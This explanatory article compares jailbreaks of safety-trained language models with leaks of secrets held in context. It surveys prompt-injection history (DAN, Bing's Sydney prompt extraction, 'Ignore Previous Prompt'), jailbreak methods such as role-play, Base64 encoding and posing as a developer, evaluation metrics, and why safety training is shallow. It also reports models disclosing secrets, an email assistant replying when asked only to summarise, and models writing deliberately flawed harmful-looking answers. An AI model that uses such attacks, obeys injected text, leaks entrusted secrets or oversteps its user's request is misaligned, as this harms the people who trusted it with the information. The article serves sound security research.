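# Jailbreak attacks on safety-trained language models, and how they differ from leaking secrets held in context

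## What is a jailbreak, and what is a secret held in context?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get the forbidden answer anyway. A *confidentiality failure* occurs when the text given to the model includes private information, such as a password or a patient's record, and that information reaches someone who has no right to it. People often discuss the two together because attackers use similar prompts for both and because both end with the model writing something it was supposed to withhold, but it is much less clear whether they are the same problem.

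A user might ask a general-purpose chat model for dangerous instructions, which its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak is any rewording or framing that gets the model to provide them anyway. A secret held in context is different. For example, a clinic might run an assistant on its website, with written directions that include the opening hours, the parking rules, the code for the staff door, 4271, and an order not to reveal the code. The door code is a secret held in context. If a visitor learns it from the assistant, confidentiality has failed, whether the visitor tricked the assistant or only asked how to get in after six.

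### How a model learns to refuse

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, which Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, write as

$$h_\theta(x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. So the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $\prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Everything a chat model writes comes out of this loop, refusals included.

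Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of internet text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but not yet much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The training text also contains a good deal of material that the developer does not want the model to repeat.

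The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes the usual later stages of training, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as its example (NIST, 2025). The first is supervised fine-tuning on a small, carefully written set of ideal replies, often called *instruction tuning*, after which the model answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Next, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which reply they would prefer. In the last stage, the chat model generates replies, the second model scores them, and training shifts the chat model's parameters towards replies that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Safety training* uses the same methods. If the ideal reply to a dangerous request is a polite refusal, and raters also prefer refusals to such requests, then refusals become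 the probable continuation of dangerous requests.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse by lowering the probability of a compliant reply. It doesn't bring that probability to zero, and the model mostly keeps the ability to write the reply. Two pieces of evidence support this. NIST lists an attack called fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone who can modify a model's parameters trains the refusals away. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on questions from 13 forbidden categories. Without a jailbreak, the models with RLHF mostly resisted the questions, but Dolly, an early open model, gave forbidden content at a mean rate of 0.857. A refusal is therefore a learned tendency that some models lack, rather than a barrier that makes the content inaccessible. Why the right prompt can override that tendency is a question about how safety training generalises.

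Developers can also add a *safety classifier*, a separate system that checks the model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks what it classifies as harmful. People usually count a prompt that gets past the classifier as a jailbreak too.

### One stream of tokens

Before each reply, the clinic assistant's application assembles a *context*, all the text the model gets: the *system prompt* (the developer's instructions, usually hidden from the user), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. In 2022 developers simply joined these pieces of text together. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) built a working translation service by adding the user's text after one fixed sentence.

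Chat models now also get text with role labels. Evertz and colleagues reproduce the template that Meta used to tune the chat version of Llama 3.1. A special marker opens a header that names the role (system, user or assistant), and another marker ends the turn. Tuning on conversations in this format trains the model to give the system prompt priority over what the user writes.

The labels carry information, but any authority they have over the model's output comes from training. Evertz and colleagues point out that the markers are "just text", and that nothing guarantees the system prompt will outrank a command in the user's message. A careful application can strip the markers from whatever a visitor types, so the visitor cannot forge a system turn, but it cannot guarantee how the labels will affect the model's output. An operating system can rely on the processor to stop an ordinary program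 from writing to protected memory, whereas a language model has no internal component that enforces the labels in this way.

Engineers have solved versions of this problem before by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how the telephone network once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling into the phone. In the 1980s, a new standard prevented this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Parameterised queries fixed this by ensuring that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command.

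In a 2022 post, Willison hoped for something like parameterised prompts. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling that fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model only ever predicts the next token, so it draws no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, but David C argues that all such measures overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and that the flaw may never be completely fixed.

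In the clinic example, the code 4271, the order to keep it secret and the visitor's message all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. The order makes a reply containing 4271 less probable, but the visitor's message can make it more probable.

### What the terms cover, and where authors disagree

*Prompt injection* means placing text in a model's input that the model follows against the wishes of its developer or user. It is *direct* if the attacker types the text into the conversation and *indirect* if the text arrives through material the model reads. In David C's example of indirect injection, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate who never uses the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on indirect injection, listed data theft among its effects. The danger grows once a model can open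 files and send messages.

*Prompt extraction* means getting a model to reveal its system prompt, in whole or in part. A visitor who extracts the clinic's whole prompt gets the door code along with the parking rules. An *in-context secret* is anything in the context that the model may use or see but must not disclose to a given party. This is a broader category that includes the door code and also a client's record in a retrieved file. It excludes text that a model memorised in training and later repeats, which is studied separately. Evertz and colleagues note that earlier work focused on attacks against alignment and leaks of training data, while data present only at run time had "escaped scrutiny".

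Authors use these words in conflicting ways, and a reader who moves between papers should expect it:

- Shen and colleagues define a jailbreak prompt as one crafted to bypass safeguards and elicit harmful content, and they count prompt injection as one strategy that jailbreak prompts use.
- An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy had it the other way round and put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. The 2025 edition has a wider heading, "direct prompting attack", and places both under it. It also separates the attacker's goals, with jailbreaks under misuse and the extraction of prompts or private context under privacy.
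- *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) goes by the disguise. A jailbreak passes a malicious prompt off as a harmless one, while an injection passes user input off as a system-level instruction. Prompt leaking then becomes a form of injection.
- Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, treat "breaking alignment" as a single goal, and they include private information that the model should protect among the outputs it may yield. On that usage the clinic's leak would be an alignment failure like any other.
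- Xia, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models*, split the field by the part of the prompt involved. Leakage is the main threat to system prompts, and jailbreaking is the main threat from user prompts. They note that other papers write "extraction" or "stealing" for what they call leakage.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from treating the terms as alternatives when they describe different kinds of things. Prompt injection describes how an attacker's text comes to act as an instruction, while jailbreak and prompt extraction describe what the attacker gets. One message can therefore be both an injection and an extraction. But a jailbreak can work on a bare model with no developer's instructions to override, and then it is hard to see what the attacker has injected anything into. Confidentiality failure also describes an outcome, and is the only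 one of the four that needs no attacker.

### Access and success

Two more terms come up in nearly every experiment. An attacker with *black-box* access sees only a model's outputs. An attacker with *white-box* access also sees the model's parameters and internal values, and can calculate how each change to the input would change the output. Shayegani and colleagues add cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. A visitor to the clinic's website has black-box access. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it, and can test attacks on it before using them against a closed model.

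*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts that meet a study's criterion of success, so it depends heavily on that criterion. Xia and colleagues describe a widely used set of harmful requests, AdvBench, on which researchers judge success by matching keywords in the reply. For prompt leakage, they list different measures: an exact match with the true prompt, a matching substring, the number of edits between the two texts, or closeness in meaning. They also describe a looser standard, under which a stolen prompt counts if it makes a model behave as the original does. For the clinic, a search for the string "4271" would catch the plainest leak but miss a reply that spelled out the digits as words.

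The rate also doesn't describe what an attacker can do by trying repeatedly, and a single success is enough to reveal a secret such as a door code. If a prompt works in 5% of independent attempts, the probability that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

### The first cases

Attacks of this kind slightly predate their name. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* dates the company's private report to OpenAI to 3 May 2022. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, instructed to translate a sentence, instead followed a command inside it. In a post the next day, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" and got GPT-3 to print its own prompt. Within days a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users got it to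 repeat its instructions in public.

The first measurements came in November, when Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, used short handwritten messages to attack 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. They named two goals: *goal hijacking*, which makes the model print a string the attacker chose, and *prompt leaking*, which makes it print the application's prompt. With a hostile sentence as the target string, hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time on text-davinci-002, the most capable GPT-3 version they tried, and 13.8% on the smallest. With a harmless target string, the rate on text-davinci-002 rose to 70%. Leaking succeeded 23.6% of the time with one wording of the request but only 2.9% with another.

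The more capable model may have been easier to hijack because it was better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The 23.6% leaking rate measures how often GPT-3 could be steered into copying out text from its context. The applications did ordinary jobs such as correcting grammar, and their prompts were hardly secrets, so the rate is weak evidence of how well a model keeps a secret it has been told to keep.

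Jailbreaking reached the public a month later. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to a December 2022 Reddit post by a 22-year-old student who gave only the name Walker. Walker's prompt asked ChatGPT to play DAN, for "Do Anything Now", a character free of the usual rules, and ChatGPT then answered questions it otherwise declined. Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected OpenAI of blocking it (the company declined to comment), changed the wording until it worked again, and numbered the versions. By the end of 2023 Shen and colleagues had collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts by 803 user accounts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets.

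The best-known extraction came in February 2023, the day after Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reports that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Bing Chat to write out the hidden text at the start of the conversation. The text included the bot's codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Another instruction, which Willison (2023) reproduces, was to decline any request for the bot's rules because they were "confidential and permanent". This has the same structure as the clinic example, except that the secret is a codename rather than a door code.

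A model can invent a plausible system prompt, so Liu's text might have been made up. A day later another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by posing as an OpenAI developer, and Microsoft then confirmed that it was genuine. By that Friday Liu's original wording no longer worked. Liu told Ars Technica that other ways to get the prompt probably remained, because people could still jailbreak ChatGPT months after its release. Soon afterwards, Liu found another way that worked.

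## How do the two threat models differ?

Liu reasoned from ChatGPT's jailbreaks to Bing's prompt, treating success at one attack as evidence about the other. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the two *threat models* match. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can do, what they want and what counts as success. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) class jailbreaking and system-prompt extraction as related but distinct objectives. They accept that jailbreak techniques can help with extraction, but warn that success on one objective does not establish success on another.

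Both attackers type into a text box, read the replies and rephrase when they fail, so the differences lie mostly in what they want.

| | Jailbreak: dangerous instructions from a chat model | Confidentiality failure: the clinic's door code |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | A harmful capability, which the model gained in training and which sits in its parameters | One particular fact, 4271, which the clinic put in the context |
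| Who sets the rule | The model's developer, for everyone | The clinic, for its own website |
| Who suffers the harm | Mostly people outside the conversation | The owner or subject of the information |
| Can the attacker get it elsewhere? | Often, from books, websites or a less guarded model | Rarely, and only from someone who knows the code |
| How an evaluator judges success | By grading how far the reply serves a forbidden goal | By comparing the reply with a known string |
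| What partial success is worth | Anything from nothing to most of a plan | Fewer codes left to try |
| Can the defender withhold the asset? | Only by training the model without the knowledge, at some cost to honest users | Yes, unless the assistant needs it for its job |

### What the attacker wants

Suppose the clinic deletes its system prompt. The model no longer has the door code, so a visitor can only guess it, with a one in 10,000 chance of being right. But the model can still write dangerous instructions, because that ability came from pretraining. It composes them rather than retrieving a finished document. Many different replies would satisfy the attacker, whereas only one number opens the staff door.

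Dangerous instructions usually have other sources too. A person whom one model refuses can try a less guarded model or a library, so a refusal protects the public only to the extent that the other routes are harder. The visitor's only alternative is somebody on the clinic's staff. A leak of four digits can therefore give an attacker more than a long jailbroken answer does. On the other hand, the clinic can change its door code the same afternoon, while a developer who learns of a jailbreak has to retrain the model or add a filter. (A patient's diagnosis is a harder case, since nobody can change that.)

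Different people write the two kinds of rule, at different times. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared test set of 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories taken from OpenAI's usage policies. A developer knows such policies before release and can train the model on thousands of examples. The clinic's rule doesn't exist until someone writes the system prompt, so training can at most teach the model a general habit of keeping whatever secrets a prompt names. Even then, the model needs some idea of what is sensitive. Evertz and colleagues point out that almost everyone considers passwords and encryption keys sensitive, but a PDF may or may not contain someone's bank details, and users may have to set their own policies.

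A jailbreak mostly endangers third parties, since the user who wrote it gets what they asked for. A leak usually harms the person or organisation that trusted the application with the information. If the secret is the system prompt, the loss may be commercial. *SoK* (2024), a review of prompt-based attacks, describes how a competitor could use a leaked prompt to replicate an application. A leaked prompt can also make the next attack easier. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a publicly disclosed flaw in Windsurf Agent, a coding assistant. Attackers could use what they learned from the leaked prompt to abuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files.

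The clinic can leave the secret out of the context, a defence that a model developer mostly lacks. The assistant does not need the door code to give opening hours, and no prompt can extract a code that was never in the context. *PerceptFence* (2026) applies this idea to assistants that watch a user's screen. It removes sensitive content before the model receives the input, so protection does not depend on the model's judgment. A developer could similarly delete dangerous documents from the training data, but the harmful ability may draw on ordinary chemistry or programming that honest users need. The clinic cannot leave information out either when the assistant has to use it, for example to tell patients their own test results.

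### Judging a jailbreak

Chao and colleagues write the jailbreaker's task as a search for a prompt $P$:

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}$$

Here $G$ is a harmful goal, $\text{LLM}(P)$ is the model's reply, and $\mathcal{T}^*$ is the set of token sequences of any length. The software samples each reply, so a prompt may work on one run and fail on the next. It can therefore make more sense to look for the prompt with the highest probability of a True verdict.

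All the difficulty is in JUDGE. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that whether a reply is a jailbreak depends on its meaning, so an exhaustive list of identifying phrases is hard to write. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time on the 200 jailbreak examples. A string-matching judge agreed with the experts on only 56% of cases and flagged 64.2% of the replies that were not jailbreaks. The best judge, a Llama 3 model with a custom prompt, agreed with the experts on 90.7%.

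Even a judge that always agreed with the experts would need a definition of success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes definitions ranging from any reply that isn't a refusal, even if its content is wrong, to only replies that are correct, complete and usable. To see how much the choice matters, Wu and colleagues took 154 replies from an earlier experiment in which models had chosen to answer a harmful request with text meant to look harmful but containing deliberate errors. Five existing evaluation methods labelled between 57.1% and 95.5% of these replies as jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues' own method, which checks each step against web sources and then checks the order of the steps, labelled 42.2%.

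They also applied the method to replies that four public benchmarks had counted as successes. On three of the four, it reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes as invalid. Two studies could therefore report very different attack success rates from the same transcripts, and *AlcaTRAz* (2026) notes that the field still has no universally adopted standard. These figures don't establish a true rate, because nobody independently checked that the 154 dishonest replies were wrong, and a developer may reasonably count a bad answer as a failure to refuse.

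A partly successful jailbreak is hard to score because its usefulness depends on what the attacker already knows. Wu and colleagues score responses from 0 for a complete refusal to 1 for a fully usable answer, and count anything above 0.25 as a jailbreak. But a procedure with one step missing might be useless to a novice and adequate for a chemist who can fill in the gap.

### Judging a leak

Evertz and colleagues define success through what they call the secret-key game. The experimenter puts a secret string $s$ in the system prompt, along with an order not to reveal it. The attacker, who has black-box access, sends a single message, and the model gives a reply $x^{res}$. An extraction algorithm $\mathcal{E}$ then tries to recover the secret from the reply, and the attacker wins if

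$$\mathcal{E}(x^{res}) = s$$

The algorithm can be a simple check for the string or a second language model instructed to find it. In the experiments, the secret was a random four-digit number, much like the clinic's code, and the results varied widely between attacks.

A substring test gives clean ground truth here because the experimenter chose the secret. The model can't have memorised a random number in training, and a single guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, so if the number appears in a reply, it almost certainly came from the prompt. The test doesn't require anyone to judge whether the reply is harmful, so two laboratories that run it on the same transcripts will get the same count.

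The substring test makes errors in both directions, though. It misses a code that the model spells out in words, encodes or describes. It also misses a reply that gives only the first two digits, although that cuts the visitor's list of candidates from 10,000 to 100. And it can flag a leak where there is none. The clinic's phone number might happen to contain 4271, and a reply that listed every four-digit number would contain the code but reveal nothing. The formal definition handles such a list better because $\mathcal{E}$ must output one value from the reply alone. Evertz and colleagues address some of the misses by adding a second model, which looks for descriptions close enough to let an attacker guess the secret, but this brings back a little of the judgment that the string match avoided.

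Longer secrets need a looser test. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, studied an attacker who sends roughly 100 queries and then produces a guess $g$ at the whole system prompt $p$. Their exact test requires every sentence of $p$ to appear in $g$. Since a changed capital letter is enough to fail it, they added an approximate test:

$$\frac{|\text{LCS}(\text{tokens}(p), \text{tokens}(g))|}{|\text{tokens}(p)|} \geq 90\%$$

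LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The measured success rate depends heavily on which test is used. On one collection of 153 role-setting prompts, the attack on the smallest Llama 2 chat model succeeded 14.4% of the time by the exact test and 76.5% by the approximate one.

Neither test suits the clinic, because both check how well a guess matches the prompt's wording and can miss the leak of a single fact. If the clinic's system prompt is 200 tokens long, the door code takes up perhaps two of them. A guess that got everything but the code right would pass the approximate test, while a reply containing only the code would fail it.

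The experimenter knows the secret, but a real attacker has to work out whether the model made up its answer. Zhang and colleagues automated this by comparing the results of many queries, reasoning that true extractions tend to agree more than invented ones. Their attack's high-confidence guesses were usually right, with precision above 90% for four of the five models they charted. The clinic's visitor can check more easily by trying the door. Someone who gets a recipe for a dangerous substance from a jailbroken model has no check as easy or as safe.

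A secret can also leak in parts across several replies. Nayan and colleagues count a system prompt as leaked if an attacker can reconstruct it by combining replies, even if the reconstruction preserves only the meaning and not the wording. Researchers can measure such leakage in bits, which covers cases where no single reply states any part of the secret.

### The same fact, a different recipient

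A string match can show that a reply contained 4271, but not that the assistant should have withheld it. The clinic may well want the assistant to answer if the person asking is a nurse on a first night shift.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy around cases like this. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that gathering and sharing information must fit the norms of the context. On this view, privacy means that information flows appropriately, and secrecy is only one form of privacy. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) lists five parameters that a complete norm must specify: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle* (the condition under which the information may pass). For example, people in the United States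 have to report their earnings to the tax authority, but colleagues don't ask one another about their salaries. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives a medical example: it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition, but not about their salary.

Now take a patient's test result held by the clinic. The assistant may give it to the patient or to the doctor treating them. It may not give it to the patient's employer, unless perhaps the patient has consented. The subject and the type of information are the same throughout, and the reply could be word for word identical. A model that refuses to discuss test results fails the patient and the doctor, and one that always discusses them will sooner or later tell the employer. No global refusal rule gets all of these cases right, because the rule would have to depend on something outside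 the text of the answer. (Strictly, Nissenbaum's theory concerns personal information, and a door code isn't about a person, but the structure carries over.)

The secret-key game leaves this problem out. In Evertz and colleagues' example, the system prompt orders the model to hide its instructions from everyone, "even if they are authorized". Since nobody is entitled to the key, a model that never wrote a digit would score perfectly. The simplification is sensible for their purpose, because they argue that a model that can't keep a secret in the game is unlikely to keep one in a deployed system. But a model that does well in the game may still fail in deployment, because it has only shown that it can obey a flat ban, which is quite close to what refusal training teaches.

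Some newer experiments include people who should get the information. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had language models play two characters, one of whom held private information that the other wanted. The models shared it with rightful recipients who needed it, but also disclosed it to people with no right to it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests computer-use agents on tasks that require them to share some facts and withhold others.

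*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues informally that no fixed policy can solve the problem. In the clinic example, an assistant that never reveals the code turns away the new nurse. If it may reveal the code to staff, any visitor can claim to be staff, and disclosure would be right if the claim were true. Without independent evidence, the assistant can't distinguish true claims from false ones, so it must either accept some lies or reject some nurses. Even an assistant that has all the facts right can face an invented emergency that seems to justify an exception.

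Their experiments suggest that training against attacks doesn't teach a model what is appropriate. They gave an email assistant messages from a colleague, along with a user's request that either permitted replies or asked only for a summary. When the user asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have sent a reply, but Llama 3.3 70B did in about half of the cases. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, did so in more than 85%. These tests measured whether the models sent replies, not whether they revealed secrets, and SecAlign is only one example of such training. The impossibility argument also depends on the assistant having no way to check a claim. If the clinic makes nurses log in, the software can identify the recipient before the model writes anything.

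Refusal rules also depend on context, so the contrast with jailbreaks is one of degree. Chao and colleagues pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request to plan a fake charity and a request to describe businesses that misused charitable donations. A developer can tell these requests apart by their content and set one rule for all users. With the test result, however, a doctor and an employer might send exactly the same question.

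Contextual integrity also makes leaks harder to judge. *Say Something Else* (2026) reports that people often disagree about what violates privacy, and concludes that fixed filtering rules can't handle privacy for an agent acting on someone's behalf. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance when one instruction leads to actions across several services, and that researchers disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory. When some recipients are entitled to the information, evaluating leaks requires a JUDGE, as evaluating jailbreaks does, and it may be no easier to build.

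### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers sort failures by the property an attacker breaks. *Confidentiality* means that information doesn't reach unauthorised people. *Integrity* means that nobody can alter data, or the way a system behaves, without authority. A jailbreak breaks integrity, since the developer meant the model to refuse and the attacker's text made it comply. A jailbreak is hard to describe as a breach of confidentiality, because dangerous instructions have no owner who shared them in trust. NIST classes jailbreaks as misuse, which also seems reasonable, because the attacker wants to use the model and corrupts its behaviour only as a means to do so.

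Any leak of the door code breaks confidentiality. If a visitor gets the code by overriding the order to keep it secret, integrity fails first and confidentiality fails as a result. But if the clinic forgot to include that order, a visitor could ask how to get in after six, and the assistant could find the code in its directions and pass it on. Integrity would be intact because the model did what its instructions allowed. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented this leak.

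### A secret in the parameters

Information that a model memorised in training falls between the two cases. It is stored in the parameters, like the ability to write dangerous instructions, and safety training may teach the model not to repeat it. But it is a specific string, like the door code, and may concern a particular person.

*Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (2023) tested whether a jailbreak could make ChatGPT reveal email addresses that appear in the Enron dataset, a public collection of a failed company's emails. For 88 frequent addresses, a direct request produced no correct answers, while a jailbreak prompt produced 26. For 100 infrequent addresses, neither approach produced any. The jailbreak seems to have overcome the model's refusals, but it couldn't supply an address the model had never learned.

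Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that this reluctance could be misleading. They call a training string *extractable* if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly, and they counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. By this measure, the model behind ChatGPT at first appeared to have memorised almost nothing. They then found an attack that made it abandon its chat style, produce text typical of the internet, and emit training data at 150 times the previous rate. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 examples. Safety training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, although this attack worked on no other production model they tried.

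Checking for success was harder than in the secret-key game, where the experimenter plants the secret in the system prompt and so already knows it. OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the output with nine terabytes of text from public datasets. They could not count memorised strings missing from that collection.

Newer work suggests the protection varies a good deal between models. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that older attacks recovered almost nothing verbatim from safety-trained open models, while a new one succeeded 2.8% to 6.0% of the time. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tried to get four commercial models to reproduce books. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a direct instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak, after which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the entire text of two books still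 in copyright. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

These results support the idea that a jailbreak can expose a specific secret as well as a general capability. They are weaker evidence about the clinic, because the model can copy a door code that appears in its context only once. To extract memorised data, an attacker has to overcome the refusal, and the model must also have memorised the string. That second requirement is probably why the infrequent email addresses stayed safe.

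### Did researchers overlook secrets in context?

Evertz and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers had not examined data present only at run time. If they were right, most of what was then known about attacks on language models concerned assets other than secrets held in context.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Perez and Ribeiro measured prompt leaking in 2022, and a system prompt is data that a model sees only at run time. Zhang and colleagues later tested eleven models, and on every one the attack recovered at least 90% of the tokens in most prompts. For GPT-4 it did so for 86% of prompts on average, even though that model receives the system prompt and the user's message with separate labels. By October 2023 the subject was established enough for Shayegani and colleagues to include a section on system prompts as intellectual property in their survey. *PLeak* (2024) automated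 the attack by optimising queries against a stand-in model, and these worked much better than queries its developers had adapted from jailbreak research. *Just Ask* (2026) concluded that developers can't keep prompts secret with current technology.

Not all of the earlier work was about prompts, either. Mireshghallah and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, ConfAIde, tests whether a model withholds a secret when the context calls for it. *PerceptFence* summarises its result as showing that even strong models leak inappropriately. Evertz and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 competition in which teams defended a secret while trying to steal the other teams' secrets. Every defence failed against at least one attack.

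Systematic measurement of secrets that a model reaches through its tools was scarce in 2024. Evertz and colleagues supplied some by placing secret keys in email, notes, calendar and cloud storage and testing 20 combinations of tools. Most of the early measurements instead treated the developer's wording as the asset to protect. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues extracted were ordinary tasks, such as a request for a haiku about a programming language, and did not contain a marked secret with an order to guard it. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier surveys often left out prompt leakage, but it says the same of jailbreaks, so this is not evidence that jailbreaks had drawn attention away from secrets.

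## Why can a prompt undo safety training?

Safety training makes harmful replies improbable but leaves the model able to write them, so a jailbreak only has to raise their probability again. Researchers have tried to explain why a prompt can do this by studying the goals that training rewards, the part of the reply that training changes, the model's internal activations as it reads a prompt, and the mathematics of probability.

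### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, is an early and influential explanation that describes two ways safety training can fail. One is *competing objectives*. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can make them conflict, for instance by adding a harmless-looking instruction about the reply's format that any refusal would violate. Instruction tuning rewarded the model for following such instructions, while safety training rewarded it for refusing harmful requests.

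The other failure is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. For example, a model may learn from the web to read Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. If safety training only included harmful requests in plain language, the model may understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested about 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety testing. Both models refused nearly all of these when asked directly, but for each model, every request succeeded with at least one method. The most effective attacks combined several techniques and exploited both weaknesses. Base64 worked some of the time on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which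 couldn't understand the encoded text. Mismatched generalisation predicts this result, since an encoded request can only succeed if the model can read it.

The 100% figure describes an attacker who keeps trying until something works. A bigger weakness of the explanation is that both labels are easy to apply after the fact. One can probably find some goal that competed with refusal in any successful attack, so direct evidence of the competition is helpful.

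*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) provides some evidence that answering and refusing seem to compete inside the model. It studied Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, focusing on those the model mostly refused. The usual instruction to answer with a single letter cut the estimated probability of refusal from about 0.5 to about 0.05. When the experimenters disabled ten of the internal components that contributed most to the answer letter, the refusal estimate rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65. Disabling these components therefore restored only a little of the refusal, and the effect was weaker still in Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3 8B.

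The newest evidence on mismatched generalisation comes from Anthropic. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. The results show that stronger models can read more kinds of disguised text, which gives safety training more to cover. They don't show how much of that Anthropic's training already covers, because the study measured how well models answered exam-style questions through a jailbreak, not how often they refused.

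### The first few tokens

If an instruction about the form of a reply can defeat a refusal, the opening words may matter more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this by comparing Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B with their safety-trained versions. They took 330 harmful requests and used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. At every position $k$ in an answer, they then calculated how far the two versions' predictions for the next token differed:

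$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the model without safety training would.

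Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*. They explain it by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only $\pi(h_1 \mid x)$, the probability of the first token. The usual methods do little to lower the probabilities of later tokens. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for the tokens that would follow one.

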